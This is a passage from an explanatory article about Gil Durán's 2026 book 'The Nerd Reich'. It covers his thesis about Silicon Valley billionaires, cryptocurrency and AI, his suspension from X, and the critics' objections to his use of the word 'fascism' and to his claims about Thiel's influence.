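On April 18, 2026, Palantir posted a manifesto of about 1,000 words on X, summarizing a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. The company called for compulsory military service and described some cultures as "dysfunctional and regressive." Durán reposted it with the comment "TLDR: Fascism." (TLDR, short for "too long; didn't read," introduces a summary.) On April 20 he received notice that X had permanently suspended his account, he wrote in The Nerd Reich's *How to Purge Palantir*. By May 3 he had appealed and lost, according to his post on the rival network Bluesky, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026).

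Durán has not quoted any reason from X for the ban, and neither did Gruber or the local news site Gazetteer SF, in *Reading Palantir*. The timing suggests that the post led to the ban but does not prove it. Durán later told Benson that his critics on the tech right "got me kicked off," but this was his inference, and he offered no evidence that anyone had asked X to act. He lost access to the site where he had discovered his subject and found many of his first readers. Gruber expected the ban to help sell the book.

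### A bestseller and the midterm elections

Avid Reader Press, part of Simon & Schuster, published *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy* on August 18, 2026. Durán announced in The Nerd Reich that the book had entered the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list at number three. The podcast host Troy (2026) gave the same ranking in *Nerd Reich Redux with Gil Durán* and wrote that the book was still on the list six weeks later. Copies of the list support a run of several weeks. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* has the book at number eight in one week, and LibraryAware's copy of the list dated October 11 has it at number ten. The rankings do not show how many copies the book sold.

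Durán spent the autumn promoting the book on television and podcasts and writing about the midterm elections. In October he told Troy that technology donors were buying both parties. He said Republicans had been easier to capture, but Democrats who kept voting for cryptocurrency bills were also doing the donors' bidding. He urged voters to ask their candidates about it.

After the vote on November 3, he wrote in The Nerd Reich that Americans had dealt "a crushing blow to Silicon Valley's dreams of eternal dominance." He then told a conference in Berlin that the result was only a start. He was also holding live online discussions for paying subscribers. One, with the writers Adam Becker and Wendy Liu, was about California Forever, which had been the subject of his first New Republic article and which local opponents were still fighting.

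## What Durán argues about Silicon Valley and AI, and what his critics answer

Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stood behind Donald Trump at his inauguration in January 2025. According to Fresh Air, Durán sees their presence as proof that 30 years of patient, well-funded work had paid off. He argues in his book that they had not come to celebrate Trump. In September 2026 he summarized his thesis for a New York audience, as transcribed in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026). He described his subject as "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who believe they are destined to end democracy, and whose weapons are cryptocurrency and AI.

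### From a 1997 book to the White House

Durán's account begins with *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, who wrote investment newsletters. They predicted that digital money would escape government control. States would then struggle to tax the rich, who could move their wealth elsewhere, and countries would break up into small polities competing for rich people as customers. Automation would destroy most jobs and concentrate wealth among a savvy few, the "sovereign individuals" of the title. Brian Tanguay explained in his review of Durán's book for the California Review of Books that these people would owe allegiance to no country.

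Durán told Democracy Now! that Peter Thiel read the book the year it came out and has credited it with inspiring PayPal, which Thiel saw as a way to get ahead of the coming digital currency. PayPal made Thiel rich but did not replace any national currency. In 2010, Thiel called technology an "incredible alternative to politics" because it let people change the world without pleading with those who would never agree. Durán told Zeteo he takes this to mean that Thiel knew his side was too small to win elections and looked to technology for power instead. Thiel's words are consistent with that, but also with a milder belief that inventions change people's lives more than laws do.

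Curtis Yarvin, the blogger whom Vance had cited, wants a country to have a chief executive with the powers of a dictator, and he imagined the United States divided into a "patchwork" of corporate territories. In a talk that Democracy Now! replayed, he argued that anything that works is a monarchy. He gave the example of the iPhone, saying that Apple has a chief executive, that China, where Apple makes it, has a dictator, and that nobody can picture the state of California building an iPhone. The comparison leaves out most of what restrains a company. Apple has to obey laws it did not write, its directors can dismiss the chief executive, and a customer who dislikes the phone can buy another. A citizen who disliked how one of Yarvin's territories was run could only leave.

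Yarvin also wrote that such a territory could turn unproductive people into biodiesel for buses. He said he was joking, then added that the poor really needed a humane alternative to genocide. Durán quotes passages like this to show what kind of writer appeals to powerful investors.

There is good evidence that Thiel and Yarvin knew each other well. Thiel's firm Founders Fund invested in Yarvin's software company, and the two men watched the 2016 election results together, according to Reason's *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?* In a private email, Yarvin called Thiel "fully enlightened" and said he "just plays it very carefully," but this is Yarvin's opinion, and he had reason to flatter himself. Durán goes too far when he says Thiel's money is the only reason anyone has heard of Yarvin, since an investment in a software company does not explain why people read Yarvin's blog.

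Balaji Srinivasan then turned the patchwork into the network state, which Durán describes as a version friendlier to startups. Thiel's backing put Vance in the Senate, and Trump made him vice president. In 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which dismissed federal workers on a large scale. Durán calls DOGE "an almost perfect expression" of Yarvin's plan. Yarvin had recommended ending foreign aid programs and purging the civil service, which he called RAGE. In a later version, he proposed that the president install a chief executive to run the government. The administration did something close to each of these, including dismantling USAID, the foreign aid agency.

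*Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them* (Barrett, 2026) notes that Musk gave at least $291 million to Trump and other Republicans in 2024, more than any other donor to the party. Trump once called cryptocurrency a scam, but Durán wrote in The Nerd Reich that Trump had since become a "crypto billionaire." This alarms Durán because he thinks cryptocurrencies exist to challenge governments by competing with them. He told the New York audience that the AI industry was now following crypto's methods for gaining political influence.

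Thiel's interest in the book, his support for Vance and his investment in Yarvin's company are well documented. It is harder to show that the ideas caused the events. Republicans wanted less foreign aid long before Yarvin began to blog, and Musk did not need these ideas to dislike regulators. Durán himself doubts that Musk reads much of this material. Still, DOGE resembles RAGE closely enough to need an explanation, particularly given Vance's 2021 interview.

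### What he means by tech fascism

In the book, Durán bases his definition of tech fascism on the origin of the word "fascism". Mussolini took the name of his movement from *fascio*, a bundle, and wanted to bind every Italian institution together under the state. Durán writes that tech fascism "bundles powerful technologies" for authoritarian ends.

He told Democracy Now! that he uses the word partly because business and government are merging, with people close to Thiel taking government posts and the Trump family going into venture capital and crypto. He adds that business and government have both joined with apocalyptic religious movements, a combination he calls "the heart of fascism." Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist are an obvious example of the religious part.

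His other reason is hierarchy. He says fascists impose a moral order, and this one puts wealthy white Western men at the top. He believes Musk accepts the basic idea that such men should rule, even if Musk has not studied the theory. Durán also rejects the word "libertarian," which many of these men used for themselves. He thinks they never objected to government itself and "just wanted to be in charge."

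### Who will control AI

Many AI researchers worry that a powerful system might not do what its makers want. Durán worries more about the makers, and even a perfectly obedient AI would not reassure him if the men in his book owned it.

Durán connects AI to accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible with little or no regulation. In KQED's summary of his work, accelerationists want this in order to bring about "a new world order." Elections, courts and regulators take time, so people in such a hurry will see democracy as an obstacle. But plenty of people want fast, lightly regulated AI for other reasons, such as medical research or profit. A reviewer for the magazine Compact observed that industry leaders now tend to argue that regulation would let China race ahead. That argument favors a stronger American state, which the accelerationists Durán describes would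 not want.

Durán also distrusts the promise that AI will create enough wealth for everyone. "We already have abundance, and we're not sharing it," he told Democracy Now! His example was the cuts to USAID, which he described as the world's richest man attacking its poorest people. If AI destroys most jobs, he sees no reason to believe that its owners will share the proceeds.

This is a persuasive reason to doubt voluntary generosity. However, governments can tax wealth whether or not its owners are generous, so his prediction depends on the owners' ability to prevent that. He has some support here too, since Barrett pointed out that Thiel has given millions to causes that include defeating a proposed tax on California's billionaires.

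Durán calls the forecasts of total job loss "apocalyptic visions." Those forecasts have become harder to dismiss. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. But Durán's argument does not depend on AI being weak, and powerful AI would make it more urgent.

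Thiel has described crypto and AI as politically opposed, which makes it awkward to treat both as weapons for dissolving countries. In his 2020 introduction to a new edition of *The Sovereign Individual*, he wrote that "AI is communist," meaning that it favors large centralized states. He thought it might even let a government control a whole economy, whereas he saw crypto as libertarian. Thiel may have changed his mind since, and a man who wants to run the state could welcome a technology that strengthens it.

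Public resistance to the industry was growing by the time the book came out. Hayes, in *Silicon Valley’s Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, introduced an interview with Durán by mentioning hostility to data centers, which house the computers that AI requires. In New York, Durán said the public mood was shifting as electricity and other prices rose, and he hoped Democrats would respond before the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon did. That November, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Opponents usually complain about utility bills, water and pollution, so the results are poor evidence that voters share Durán's view of the owners, but they do show that local governments can still refuse the industry something it wants.

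### How reviewers received the book

Most early reviews were favorable. Publishers Weekly gave the book a starred review and called it a "transfixing debut," Durán told his subscribers in *A ‘transfixing debut’ with an ‘ominous look’ at tech*. Tanguay found "considerable research and incisive writing" behind its strong language. In *Frightened Little Boys*, Vetter (2026) read it as a "grotesque pantomime" in which very powerful people rediscover, at enormous cost, problems that humanity solved long ago.

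Several critics admired the book as a work of synthesis. One, quoted on the review-collecting site Book Marks, said that people know odd facts about technology billionaires without understanding what they add up to, and that Durán's command of the details provides that understanding. Another found "not a lot of original reporting" in the book but valued how it assembles the work of scores of journalists and scholars. A third thought its ambition and scope sometimes got in the way, but praised Durán for not sacrificing accountability to gain access to his subjects.

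Durán would probably accept the remark about reporting. In a passage quoted in China Heritage's *Contra Trump*, he calls his work "largely a survey" of what the billionaires have been reading and thinking. If most of the facts were already public, the book's value depends on whether he has connected them correctly.

Barrett decided that Musk and Thiel's power over government and business justified another book about them, but he had doubts about the emphasis of *The Nerd Reich*. He found it to be mostly about Thiel, although the publisher had marketed it as a book about Silicon Valley. He also wanted much less discussion of *The Sovereign Individual*, which he thought sounded ridiculous. The most detailed objections came from Compact, whose reviewer considered Durán's book alongside five others on technology and politics.

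### Belief or financial interest

Durán writes that the industry's embrace of Trump "wasn't just about money" and "revealed its true face." The industry's past donations make this hard to accept as a description of the whole industry. Compact's reviewer notes that 80 percent of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton and allied committees in 2016, and that their employees gave her $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. A 2017 survey of 600 technology leaders found that 8 percent had voted for Trump.

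The reviewer prefers the explanation in *Gilded Rage*, by Jacob Silverman, the journalist who had looked into the rumors about Durán's funding. After the 2008 recession, interest rates near zero brought venture capital firms a lot of cash, and they made fortunes even from companies without a workable business. Inflation ended this during the pandemic. The industry then needed favors from government, and Trump, in Silverman's words, "for a fee, would give them virtually anything they wanted."

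Durán can reply that Thiel held his views long before interest rates rose, as the 2010 remark shows. He also told Democracy Now! that other billionaires had changed, and attributed this to their reaction to Occupy, #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the pandemic. That account is more plausible than the claim that they were revealing their true face, but the two do not fit together well, because if events in 2020 radicalized these men, they had not been hiding the same beliefs all along. Before the midterms, Durán warned that technology donors were buying both parties, which also sounds more like ordinary lobbying than a crusade.

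Political belief probably explains Thiel's actions better than those of most of the executives at the inauguration. The test is whether donors keep to their principles when doing so would cost them money. If Democrats return to power and offer the industry good terms, executives who supported Trump for business reasons will go back to them, but committed opponents of democracy will not. Compact's reviewer thinks the alliance with Trump may not last.

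### Whether "fascism" is the right word

Compact's reviewer called the passage about bundles an "etymological red herring," because many kinds of government try to bring institutions together. He recommended George Orwell's 1944 advice to use the word "fascism" with care and not as a swearword. The criticism of the passage is fair, because a word's origin does not settle its meaning, and by this test any centralized government would be partly fascist.

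Durán's argument from hierarchy and the merger of business with government is better, but it also has problems. Mussolini put business under the state, whereas Durán describes businessmen taking over the state. Fascists also glorified the nation, while Yarvin and Srinivasan want to break nations up. The fascist label fits Palantir's call for compulsory military service better than it fits a network state, but Compact's reviewer considers the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, a Cold War liberal born in the wrong generation.

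Part of this dispute is about what "fascist" means, which evidence can't settle. The rest depends on what the government does. A government that cancels elections, outlaws its opponents or sends gangs to attack them is behaving as fascist governments did. The United States held midterm elections in November 2026, and Durán celebrated the result as a defeat for Silicon Valley. That counts against calling the country fascist, though a movement can have fascist aims it hasn't achieved. "Authoritarian" would cover most of what Durán documents and be easier to defend.

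### How much power Thiel has

According to Compact, Durán presents Thiel as "the real power behind the throne" in Trump's second administration. The reviewer finds this somewhat implausible, since Thiel stayed out of the 2024 campaign and has spent much of his time since lecturing on theology. Musk, who did pay for the campaign, lasted only briefly in government.

Durán argues that Thiel works through other people. His main example is Vance, and he credits Thiel even with Vance's conversion to Catholicism. When Anjali Kamat and Amy Goodman interviewed Durán for Democracy Now!, Kamat cited a Bloomberg count of 16 people in the administration connected to Thiel. Goodman mentioned a Washington Post report that Trump had privately told donors he wanted Vance to win the presidency in 2028.

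These connections give Thiel more access to the government than almost any other citizen has, but they do not show that he directs it. An official who once worked for Thiel may agree with him, owe him nothing or have quarreled with him since. Vance's future now depends more on Trump's approval than on Thiel's money.

Decisions on which Thiel and Trump wanted different things would provide better evidence. If records or testimony showed that officials repeatedly sided with Thiel in those cases, Durán's phrase would be accurate. Palantir's contracts are a weaker test because an administration that wants more surveillance and deportations has its own reasons to buy the software. Without the stronger evidence, it is safer to call Thiel an important patron of people in power.

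### Whether events followed the blueprint

Compact's reviewer noticed that Durán's book does not explain how ideas he considers so poor worked so well as a blueprint. Durán dismisses *The Sovereign Individual* as having "zero academic merit," yet says that Thiel's hopes and fears, which that book inspired, "have largely come to pass." He calls Srinivasan's theory "stunningly undercooked" but thinks the United States under Trump has come to resemble "a de facto network state."

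The reviewer answers that they did not. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected large states to lose power and fragment. Thiel acknowledged in 2020 that the biggest development since the book appeared had been the rise of China, a strong centralized state. In the United States, technology companies have merged with the government instead of escaping it. They want its contracts and help with data centers. Even crypto, which began as a way around the state, is now tied to federal policy.

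On this point the reviewer prefers *Muskism* (2026), by Ben Tarnoff and Quinn Slobodian, whose earlier book had set Durán on the subject. They argue that Musk gained power over governments without having to govern, by making them depend on SpaceX's rockets and Starlink's satellites, and that he never wanted to escape government. This explains Musk's career well without relying on a prophecy from 1997.

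Durán can partly answer this because he describes a strategy of "voice," or capturing existing institutions, as well as one of escape. Garry Tan's plan for San Francisco was an early case, and DOGE would be a much larger one. Durán told Democracy Now! that these men "weren't against the government, unless they don't get to be the government." Such men would naturally stop trying to leave once they had won. But this makes the theory very hard to disprove, because if founding a new country and taking over an old one both count as following the blueprint, almost anything ambitious that a billionaire does in politics will confirm it.

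The argument is stronger if it separates predictions from instructions. *The Sovereign Individual* mainly made predictions, and its central one about states has failed so far. Yarvin gave instructions, and the administration did several of the things he recommended. Drafts, messages or testimony from the people who planned DOGE could show whether they took the program from him or arrived at it independently.

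The network state is easier to test, because one can check whether any such community governs itself without a host country's permission. Srinivasan's Network School, a settlement he set up in Malaysia near Singapore, failed this test. In July 2026 The Nerd Reich reported that Malaysia had crushed the school and that Srinivasan was moving to Kazakhstan, where he will also need the government's permission.
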